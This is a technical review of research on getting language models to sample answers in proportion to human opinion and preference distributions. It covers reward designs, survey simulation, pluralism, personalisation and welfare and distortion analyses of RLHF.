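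Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70/30. That only required copying numbers from the prompt, but GPT-4o was also better at describing than sampling on 100 OpinionQA questions where the prompt didn't include the percentages. When it answered as 100 people with different backgrounds, the pooled answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey, compared with 0.22 for the distribution it stated in a single call. In a smaller test, 57% of person-question pairs produced the same answer all 50 times.

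More recent models have the same problem. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told three Gemini models to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3 Flash picked its least favoured server 3.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash picked theirs about 0.1% of the time. Gu and colleagues also found that changing the temperature didn't fix the bias on other sampling tasks. However, strong models could convert a random number supplied to them into a draw from the right distribution, so some applications can avoid the problem without training.

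Post-training seems to make the distribution of a model's sampled answers less like the human one. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which have had no post-training, with tuned versions on 59 survey questions about economics. For the sampled distributions, the models answered in free text and another model sorted the answers into the survey's options. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers.

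| Model | Base, sampled | Tuned, sampled | Base, stated | Tuned, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

An even split among the options would have scored 0.271. The base models' samples were about that accurate, and the tuned models' samples were much worse. Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested only on stating distributions, did best at 0.142. Jang and colleagues also measured OLMo 2's sampling error through its training and found that it rose at every stage. On five simple targets, the error was 0.24 before post-training, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

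Stated distributions also have errors. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared them with token probabilities. On questions from the World Values Survey, the two had different top answers 37% of the time, averaged over three models. A further test with six models measured entropy on a scale where 1 is an even split. The average was 0.75 for human answers, 0.32 for token probabilities and 0.85 for stated distributions. A developer without survey data could use a stated distribution as the target, but the trained policy would then spread its answers too evenly.

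### Why a fixed reward per answer cannot work

Maximising a fixed reward makes the policy always give the highest-reward answer, however small its lead, because the expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities. Suppose answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, and the policy gives A with probability p and B otherwise. The expected reward is p r_A + (1 − p) r_B, a straight line in p, so it is highest at p = 1 if r_A is larger and at p = 0 if r_B is larger. If the two rewards are equal, the expected reward is the same for every p, and a 70/30 split between A and B scores no better than a 10/90 split.

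Rewarding the model for predicting what individual people chose has the same effect. If 70% of people chose A, the rest chose B, and the model can't tell who chose which, always predicting A is right 70% of the time. Predicting A for a random 70% of people and B for the rest is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

The reward therefore has to depend on how often the policy already gives each answer, as the entropy regulariser does through −log π(y). Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B. If the policy gives A 90% of the time, B must get a higher reward than A, even though most people prefer A. If the policy gives each answer half the time, A must get the higher reward. At 70/30 the rewards must be equal, or training would push the policy away from the target.

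*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) derives rewards like this from several measures of the distance between the policy and the target. Up to a constant, an answer's reward is the rate at which the distance falls as that answer becomes more likely. The table shows four of these rewards applied to a 70/30 target.

| Distance to reduce | Reward for answer y | A at 90/10 | B at 90/10 | B at 99/1 |
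|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, ½ Σ (π − π*)² | π*(y) − π(y) | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| KL(π* ‖ π) | π*(y)/π(y) − 1 | −0.22 | 2.00 | 29.00 |
| KL(π ‖ π*) | log( π*(y)/π(y) ) | −0.25 | 1.10 | 3.40 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½ log( m(y)/π(y) ) | −0.06 | 0.35 | 1.37 |

In the last row, m is the average of the policy and the target, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of their two KL divergences from m. All four rewards are zero when the policy matches the target.

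At each step, training has to treat the policy's frequency in the reward as a fixed number. This is easy to get wrong with the squared distance. A developer who chose the policy with the highest average of π*(y) − π(y) would end up at 60/40, because that average also rewards the policy for being spread out.

The rewards differ most when an answer has almost disappeared. With the squared distance, B's reward never exceeds 0.3, however rare B becomes, whereas both KL rewards grow without limit. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write maths solutions in five human languages, or code in five programming languages, in set proportions. They also rewarded correct answers. When the target excluded two languages and gave the other three equal shares, the squared distance gave the worst match on all three datasets. For code, the Jensen–Shannon divergence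 from the target was 0.095 with the squared distance and 0.006 with the reward based on KL(π ‖ π*).

Accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with a reward for correctness alone. Some of this loss may come from the targets, since one ruled out Python and C++, the model's strongest programming languages.

These rewards count categories and not exact texts, so extra wordings of an answer don't inflate its share.

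### Scoring the group or scoring each answer

In practice, training has to estimate the policy's frequencies from samples. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) does this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, gives each one a reward and subtracts the group's average reward from it. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

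The model learns nothing if the whole group is compared with the target and every answer in it gets the same score, because each score then equals the group average and subtracting that average leaves zero. Arabi and colleagues tried to get around this by splitting 256 answers into four subgroups of 64 and comparing the subgroups' scores. This produces a signal, but it favours the wrong policy because it reduces the expected distance between a batch of 64 samples and the target, rather than the distance between the policy and the target.

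For example, suppose a coin should land heads 0.5% of the time. A batch of 64 flips can't contain exactly 0.5% heads, because even one head is 1.6%. A policy that never gives heads always misses the target by 0.5 percentage points, while a policy that gives heads exactly 0.5% of the time produces batches that miss it by 0.73 points on average. The policy that never gives heads therefore gets a better group score on average.

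Their solution is to give each answer its own reward:

2 ( π*(y) − the share of the other answers in the group that are also y )

Suppose a group of ten answers contains nine As and one B, and the target is 70% A and 30% B. For each A, eight of the other nine answers are also A, so its reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.889) = −0.38. For the B, none of the other answers is B, so its reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. Subtracting the group's average of −0.28 leaves −0.10 for each A and 0.88 for the B, so training makes B more likely.

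Leaving out the answer being scored removes a small bias. If each answer counted itself, the reward would depend slightly less on how often the others gave the same answer, and the policy would concentrate too much. Arabi and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the average update reduces the squared distance Σ (π − π*)² as directly as possible. Subtracting the group's average brings back a small bias towards common answers. With groups of 64 and a 70/30 target, the best policy becomes 70.3/29.7.

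The same method can minimize total variation instead. Its slope depends only on whether an answer is too common or too rare, so the reward becomes +1 for an answer that is too rare in the group and −1 for one that is too common. This works about as well unless the target includes very rare answers. An answer that should appear 0.1% of the time looks too rare if it is absent from the other 63 answers, and too common if it appears among them even once. Training settles where these two cases are equally likely, which puts the answer's probability at about 1.1%, eleven times too high. On targets with many rare answers, the final distance was 0.60 with this version and 0.10 with the version that uses the size of the gap.

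Neither version can reward an answer that never appears. Once every answer in a group uses the same language, the frequency rewards are all equal, so they can't bring a missing language back. In some of Kulkarni and colleagues' runs, a language in the target fell below 2% of answers, even though they had first fine-tuned the model to use all five languages.

### How well the method works

Arabi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on prompts that describe a distribution, such as a biased coin, and ask for one draw. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, training reduced the model's probability of heads from 68% to 4%. The next table shows results on 100 target distributions of types that weren't used in training. The error is the median total variation distance, minus the error that a perfect sampler would make in the same number of draws. The last two columns show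 scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions.

| Method | Error | MMLU (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| Asking for several answers with probabilities | 0.518 | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| Supervised training on the stated probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2 | 28.1 |
| Reward for each answer | 0.376 | 58.3 | 52.8 |

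The new reward had the lowest error and kept the model's other abilities, but an error of 0.376 is still large. Supervised training matched the distributions more closely on the types the model had practised, including versions with new parameters, where its error was 0.09 against 0.16. Its main disadvantage was that it damaged the model's other abilities. The group score didn't lower the error on most of the training targets.

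Results were much better on tasks with at most six possible answers. One task used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with each country's answers. Training on this task and on draws from an urn removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of both kinds, and 61% to 72% on questions about book preferences, which were not part of the training. These prompts stated the target distribution, so they tested whether the model could follow given numbers, not whether it could predict people's opinions. When the model had to infer the probabilities from context, training removed 56% to 69% of the error. Training lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 percentage points.

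### Fitting survey shares directly

For multiple-choice questions, a developer can also train on the survey shares without sampling any answers. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the token probabilities π(y) to minimise

−Σ π*(y) log π(y)

This loss equals KL(π* ‖ π) plus a constant, so it is lowest when the model's distribution π matches the target π*. Every option contributes to the loss, including ones the model would never sample. The method is harder to apply when the model reasons before answering, because an answer's probability is then a sum over every possible chain of reasoning.

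Many survey questions have ordered options, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not at all". Total variation ignores the order. If everyone chose "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would be just as wrong as one that always answered "not at all". The Wasserstein distance corrects this by counting how many steps the probability has to move:

W = Σ |F(k) − F*(k)|

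Here F(k) and F*(k) are the shares of the model's and the population's answers that fall on option k or an earlier one. The distance W is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second. Santurkar and colleagues convert W into an alignment score, 1 − W/(N − 1), where N is the number of options. The two models score 0.67 and 0.

A high alignment score doesn't rule out collapse. If people split 10/40/40/10 across four answers, a model that always answers "a fair amount" still scores 0.77. The score also favours populations whose opinions are evenly spread. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that, among 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-best match for the stated answers of Olmo 3.1 32B, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. They attribute this to Mongolia's survey answers being split almost evenly.

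Survey shares come from samples of people, so a model that reproduces the training shares perfectly also reproduces their sampling error. In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) question the need for such a model, since the shares themselves would do just as well. They try to improve on the shares by combining information across groups.

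The method has two stages. The first fits the model to the share of each group, such as young rural women, that gave each answer. The second compares pairs of groups that differ in one respect, such as rural and urban. It uses all the pairs that differ in the same way to estimate how that difference shifts the answers. It then applies the shift to the larger group's predicted distribution and trains the smaller group's prediction towards the result. If only a dozen young rural women answered a question, the model can learn about them from young urban women and the usual difference between urban and rural answers.

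Huang and colleagues tested this on five surveys from Europe, China and the wider world, with 20 questions from each. They drew a small training sample and treated the full survey as the truth. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the full survey.

| Source of the estimate | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model without training | 0.808 | 0.942 | 0.951 |
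| The training shares, with no model | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Supervised training on the shares | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Distribution Shift Alignment | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

Ordinary supervised training was barely better than using the training shares directly, and with Llama it was slightly worse. The researchers estimate that the two-stage method needs 53% to 69% less survey data for similar accuracy, so a survey of 1,000 people could shrink to between about 310 and 470. The method assumes that each background factor shifts opinion independently, so it could be inaccurate where, say, living in the countryside affects young and old people differently. With Llama on one of the European surveys, the two-stage method did slightly worse than the training shares, with a distance of 0.139 against 0.137.

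### New questions and different groups

The savings above apply to questions for which the developer already has some answers. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on new questions. Supervised training on the share of OpinionQA respondents who chose each answer reduced the average Wasserstein distance between the model's and humans' answer distributions from 0.22 to 0.13 on test questions. Using one temperature for all questions gave 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question gave 0.11, but this requires knowing the human answers in advance. In a separate experiment, training on one topic nearly always improved the match on others, especially related ones. For example, training on politics helped with questions about trust in institutions.

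Open-ended questions were much harder. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people to name, for example, something that people read besides books. Training reduced the average total variation distance on test questions by only 0.07, to 0.67. The share of questions for which none of the model's answers matched any human answer fell from 30% to 20%. Training on these short answers also improved the model's MMLU results, but it made the model cut off about a third of its short stories early and tell jokes without punchlines. The model has 1 billion parameters and is far below the current state of the art, so larger models may well do better.

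A model can match a whole population's answers and still get the groups within it wrong. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer OpinionQA questions as people with given backgrounds. One version was rewarded only for predicting each person's actual answer. Another also received a frequency reward, which compares an answer's share within a demographic group with how often the model has recently given that answer. A third used supervised training on survey shares. The last column gives the correlation between the model's group differences and the real ones.

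| Training | Correct predictions (%) | Jensen–Shannon, familiar questions | Jensen–Shannon, new questions | Group differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward only | 51.6 | 0.104 | 0.103 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy and frequency rewards | 52.4 | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| Supervised on shares | 47.2 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.08 |

Adding the frequency reward reduced the divergence by 34.5% on familiar questions and 14.6% on new ones. Supervised training matched the shares far more closely but captured little of how groups differ. Predicting the overall shares for everyone, whatever their background, gave a divergence of 0.007 on familiar questions. Most groups' answers are evidently so close to the average that the differences between them barely affect the divergence.

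The accuracy reward probably explains much of the remaining gap in the second row, because Ma and colleagues gave the two rewards equal weight. Suppose a question has two unordered answers, A and B, and a group splits 70/30 between them, but the model can't tell the group's members apart. If the policy gives A with probability p, A gets an average reward of (0.7 − p) + 0.7 and B gets (0.3 − (1 − p)) + 0.3, where the second term in each sum is the accuracy reward. These are equal at p = 0.9, so the best policy answers 90/10. With a tenth of the weight on accuracy, it would answer 72/28.

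## Whether matching is the right goal

Matching a distribution of human preferences might not be the right goal, even if a developer could do it exactly. The case for matching has three premises: people really disagree, the size of each side matters, and a model with millions of users shouldn't erase minority views.

Labellers disagreed 37% and 23% of the time in the two projects mentioned earlier, and surveys show divided opinion on many questions. It is less clear how much of this disagreement comes from differences in taste.

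Few people would want a model to treat a 51/49 split like a 99/1 split, even though the majority is the same in both. Matching preserves the difference, but a user who gets one answer can't see it. If 70% of people prefer answer A, even 50 separate answers would only let a user estimate that share to within about 13 percentage points. Matching is useful to a researcher who samples the model many times, but most users would learn more from a sentence saying that about 70% of people prefer A.

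The argument about minorities is strongest for groups whose members share many unpopular views. Suppose people ask a model ten questions, each with a 70/30 split. If a different random 30% are in the minority each time, always giving the majority answer pleases each person on seven questions on average, while matching pleases them on 5.8. Only about six people in a million would dislike all ten majority answers. But if the same 30% are in the minority every time, the majority answers never please them, while matching pleases them on three questions on average.

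### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to reflect diverse views:

- Distributional pluralism means giving answers in the same proportions as a target population.
- Overton pluralism means giving the whole range of reasonable answers, either as a set or in one reply that combines them. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.
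- Steerable pluralism means adopting a particular perspective when the user or the context calls for it.

Preference matching is a form of distributional pluralism, but it matches the replies people prefer, which may differ from the opinions they hold. Suppose 70% of people want to lower a speed limit and 30% don't, but 90% of the whole group would rather read a reply that covers both sides. A model that matched opinions would argue for the lower limit 70% of the time, while one that matched preferences would give the balanced reply 90% of the time.

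Training on preferences can lead to Overton pluralism if labellers see balanced replies and like them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that RLHF may already have this effect, though they call for more study. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar view that long replies typically include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives directly. An earlier system needed extra models for particular communities and another model to summarise their answers.

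With a balanced reply, users don't depend on chance to see their own view. However, unless the reply gives the share of people who hold each view, it can make a 99/1 split look like a 51/49 one. Matching is better suited to requests that call for only one answer, such as a joke or a name for a cat.

### How many users get the answer they want

Suppose 70% of users want answer A, 30% want answer B, and the model can't tell which users want which. Always answering A satisfies 70% of them. Matching, which answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, satisfies only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). When each user gets only one answer, no policy does better than always answering A.

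The result changes if users see several independent samples and can pick the one they like. If the policy gives A with probability p, then k samples satisfy this share of users:

1 − 0.7(1 − p)^k − 0.3p^k

| Policy | One sample (%) | Two samples (%) | Four samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Matching, 70/30 | 58.0 | 79.0 | 92.2 |
| Even split, 50/50 | 50.0 | 75.0 | 93.8 |
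| Best policy for that number | 70.0 | 79.0 | 94.4 |

With k samples, where k is at least 2, the best odds of A over B are (7/3)^(1/(k − 1)). With two samples this is 7/3, so matching is exactly right. With four, the best split is 57/43, and it gets closer to even as k grows.

Matching is not generally the best policy for two samples when there are more than two possible answers. If half of users want coffee, 30% want tea and 20% want milk, the best policy gives these answers 61%, 35% and 3% of the time. That policy satisfies 61.3% of users, compared with 60.0% for matching. The calculation is a good argument for varied answers, but a weaker one for reproducing the human proportions.

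Cai and Zheng study the same question for any number of responses. They call their goal asymptotic universal alignment, because their guaranteed win rate against any rival's single response, k/(k + 1), approaches 100% as the number of samples k grows. Guaranteeing 95% takes 19 samples, and guaranteeing 99% takes 99. No method can guarantee a higher rate for a given k, because if people choose among k + 1 responses at random, a model that shows k of them wins against the remaining one k/(k + 1) of the time.

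Always answering A meets the 67% guarantee for two samples, because 70% of people prefer A to B, but it can't meet the 75% guarantee for three. A policy that picks uniformly among all possible responses needs about as many samples as there are responses to get close to 100%. Cai and Zheng recommend the equilibrium policy of their game with k + 1 players, but this policy depends on how many samples users will see. If users look at fewer, the guarantee shrinks in proportion. A policy designed for nine samples guarantees only 10% to a user who reads one, whereas NLHF guarantees 50%.

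A policy that matches first-choice shares has no comparable guarantee. Suppose 1,000 people each have a different favourite but all have the same second choice. Nine samples from this policy include a given person's favourite 0.9% of the time and never include the shared second choice. A policy that always gave the second choice would therefore beat all nine samples more than 99% of the time.

The Plackett–Luce target does much better for these people. Their pairwise preferences fit the BTL model exactly, and the shared second choice is 999 times as likely as each favourite, so the matching policy gives that second choice half the time. But this target has no general guarantee either. In the breakfast example, a response sampled from the matching policy beats "coffee" in only 42% of comparisons, less than the 50% that NLHF guarantees.

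These calculations assume that users read every sample and choose well. Cai and Zheng note that users may not want to read many responses, and that an automatic selector could make mistakes.

### Taste or noise

Comparisons alone don't show whether a minority of labels comes from different tastes or from mistakes. If 37% is the chance that two labellers disagree about a pair, and every pair is equally divisive, then labels split about 76/24 on each pair. Either different tastes or mistakes could explain the 24%.

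A split can also come from people whose own choices vary. If every user mildly prefers A and picks it 70% of the time, always answering A could be better for all of them.

Asking the same people again would help show whether the 76/24 split comes from stable tastes or independent mistakes. With stable tastes, nearly everyone will repeat their answer, while independent mistakes will make people contradict themselves 37% of the time. A developer could then train the model to match only the stable part of the disagreement.

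However, people can also be consistently wrong, for instance if they misread a question the same way twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues cite sixty years of behavioural research showing that people answer questions on which they have no real opinion, form preferences on the spot and interpret the same question differently. They say these problems are common in the value judgements that matter most for alignment, and that researchers should check whether labels measure preferences before deciding how to combine them. Such errors affect any method that learns from comparisons, but they are a particular problem for matching because it reproduces them as often as they occur in the labels. Always giving the majority answer removes them as long as the majority is right.

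Halpern and colleagues note that treating disagreement as noise has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. It is a reasonable default for tasks like checking a calculation, but not for matters of taste like choosing a poem.

### Harmful answers and who decides

Some minority preferences are dangerous or factually wrong. If 1% of labellers preferred harmful medical advice, a model that matched the full distribution of preferences would give that advice about 10,000 times in a million replies. Preference collapse would do some good here by removing that advice.

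Supporters of matching can reply that it applies only to questions of taste and opinion, and that a developer can first remove unacceptable answers without changing the relative odds of the rest.

Someone still has to decide which answers are unacceptable and which prompts are matters of opinion. Overton pluralism has the same difficulty, because someone must decide which answers are "reasonable" enough to include. Treating a factual question as a matter of opinion makes the model give false answers as often as people believe them, while treating a matter of opinion as fact leaves out the minority's views.

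In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that choices of this kind give power to whoever makes them. They reply that RLHF already involves such choices, because the developer decides who labels the data and therefore whose preferences count. Making the choices explicit at least allows people to contest them. This is a fair reply, but they leave open who should decide, treating it as a question of governance.

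### Personalisation and representative samples

A model that can identify what each user wants doesn't need to randomize its answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user who want opposite answers. Any fixed distribution over the answers satisfies half the users on average, while giving each type its preferred answer satisfies everyone.

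Imperfect personalisation can still satisfy more people than matching. In the 70/30 example, a model that guesses each user's preference beats matching if it is right more than 58% of the time, and beats always answering A if it is right more than 70% of the time.

The evidence that personalisation works in practice is mixed. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) cites studies in which personalised methods did better and others in which non-personalised methods often matched or beat them. Kang's theory offers a possible explanation. It assumes that all users judge responses by the same underlying features but weight them differently. If the users' weights vary enough to reveal every feature that could change the best response, a simple learning method's total error stays bounded over time. If they don't, the total error of any method in a broad class keeps growing, at least logarithmically.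 A developer with many similar users may therefore learn little about how to serve an unusual one.

Personalisation also doesn't help when the model knows nothing about the user or when many people will read the same text. It can't replace matching in a simulated survey either, because the purpose of the survey is to estimate the distribution of answers.

Another practical weakness of matching is that it needs a representative sample. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, Kreuter treats RLHF as a form of survey design and argues that the preferences it collects in practice aren't pluralistic. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise from a small set of labellers to a much wider population.

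Suppose 90% of young people and 50% of older people prefer A. If half the labellers are young, 70% of labellers prefer A. If only a quarter of the model's users are young, 60% of users do. A policy that matches the labellers perfectly would give A ten percentage points more often than users prefer it, while a policy that always gives the majority answer would give A whether it followed the labellers or the users. Developers could correct for this difference by weighting labellers' answers, as pollsters do, but only if they know the labellers' backgrounds and how the users differ from them.

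### What matching does for welfare

Counting satisfied users treats every preference as equally strong. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and try to maximise the average. Each user compares responses by their own BTL model, in which the reward is b times the utility. A larger b makes people's choices more consistent. (The paper calls this quantity β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

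They measure a method by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the best possible average utility.

Some distortion is unavoidable because comparisons don't fully show how strongly people feel. Suppose b is 5 and there are many responses. For 20% of people, response A has utility 1 and every other response has utility 0. For the other 80%, A has utility 0 and every other response has utility 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A, while the majority chooses the alternative only 62% of the time, so the vote between A and any other response is about 50/50. A's average utility is 0.2 and the others' is 0.08, but a method that uses only one comparison per person can't distinguish A from the others.

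Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

This is about 2.5 when b is 5. NLHF achieves the bound. For large b, RLHF without a KL limit has a worst-case distortion of at least about b and at most on the order of b². With a KL limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with b.

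They don't analyse preference matching, but an example is easy to work out from their definitions. Suppose everyone agrees that A is worth 1 and that each of 1,000 other responses is worth 0. With b at 5, A wins 99.3% of comparisons, and both NLHF and RLHF without a KL limit always give A. Under the Plackett–Luce model, A has a weight of e⁵, or about 148, and each of the others has a weight of 1. A matching policy therefore gives A only 148/1,148 of the time, or 13%. Its distortion is 7.7, and this grows without limit as the number of worthless responses increases. Matching reproduces the few votes against A as if they were real preferences, although they are noise in this model.

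Random dictatorship, which matches first-choice shares, avoids this failure, since everyone's favourite is A. Wojtowicz and colleagues study it in a model where people's utilities depend linearly on features of the responses. They prove that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, but that the worst-case distortion is unbounded. Distortion becomes very large when a small group cares intensely about something and almost everyone else weakly prefers the opposite. In their data on kidney allocation, food donations, language model responses and trolley problems, however, random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare.

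Wojtowicz and colleagues also study matching on questions with two options. They fit one reward to everyone's comparisons and have the model choose between the options with the BTL probability. If the training questions are typical of those the model will answer, each user's average welfare is the same as under random dictatorship, where the model copies the choice of a labeller picked at random for each question. On a dataset with 2,387 annotators, matching, random dictatorship and the policy with the highest average welfare each left some people worse off than a coin flip between the options.

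Their alternative is to maximise average welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. In the 70/30 example, guaranteeing each group its preferred answer at least 30% of the time leads to the matching policy. A minimum of 20% leads to 80/20, and requiring that nobody does worse than a coin flip leads to 50/50. This makes the level of minority protection an explicit choice, whereas matching fixes it at the minority's share of the population.

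In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab from the original paper, defend RLHF against the exponential result. They trace the problem to a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference model produces. If the two distributions are the same, RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards has a distortion on the order of b, the best possible up to a constant. If they differ, the researchers describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

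This weakens the welfare case against RLHF, but it doesn't resolve the concern about minorities. If A's and B's supporters feel equally strongly, always answering A gives the highest average utility and has a distortion of 1, although the 30% who prefer B never get the answer they want.

Brodkey and colleagues address this by comparing each group's welfare with the best that any single distribution could do for that group. For the 70/30 example, the shares of satisfied users are:

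| Policy | All users (%) | A's supporters (%) | B's supporters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| Matching, 70/30 | 58 | 70 | 30 |
| Even split, 50/50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Each group's favourite | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Matching is better for B's supporters than always answering A, but the model still answers B only 30% of the time, so their distortion is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. An even split would reduce this to 2 but leave A's supporters worse off.

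Brodkey and colleagues train a policy that can give different groups different answers. With enough data, it meets the bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, even if the groups overlap and each person makes only one comparison. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the model to always give that answer, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

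The developer has to name the groups in advance, and the model needs information about which ones a user belongs to. If group membership doesn't help predict what the user wants, the worst-case bound is no better than for a single distribution. The developer then can't achieve the result in the last row of the table and has to decide how much of the majority's satisfaction to give up for the minority.
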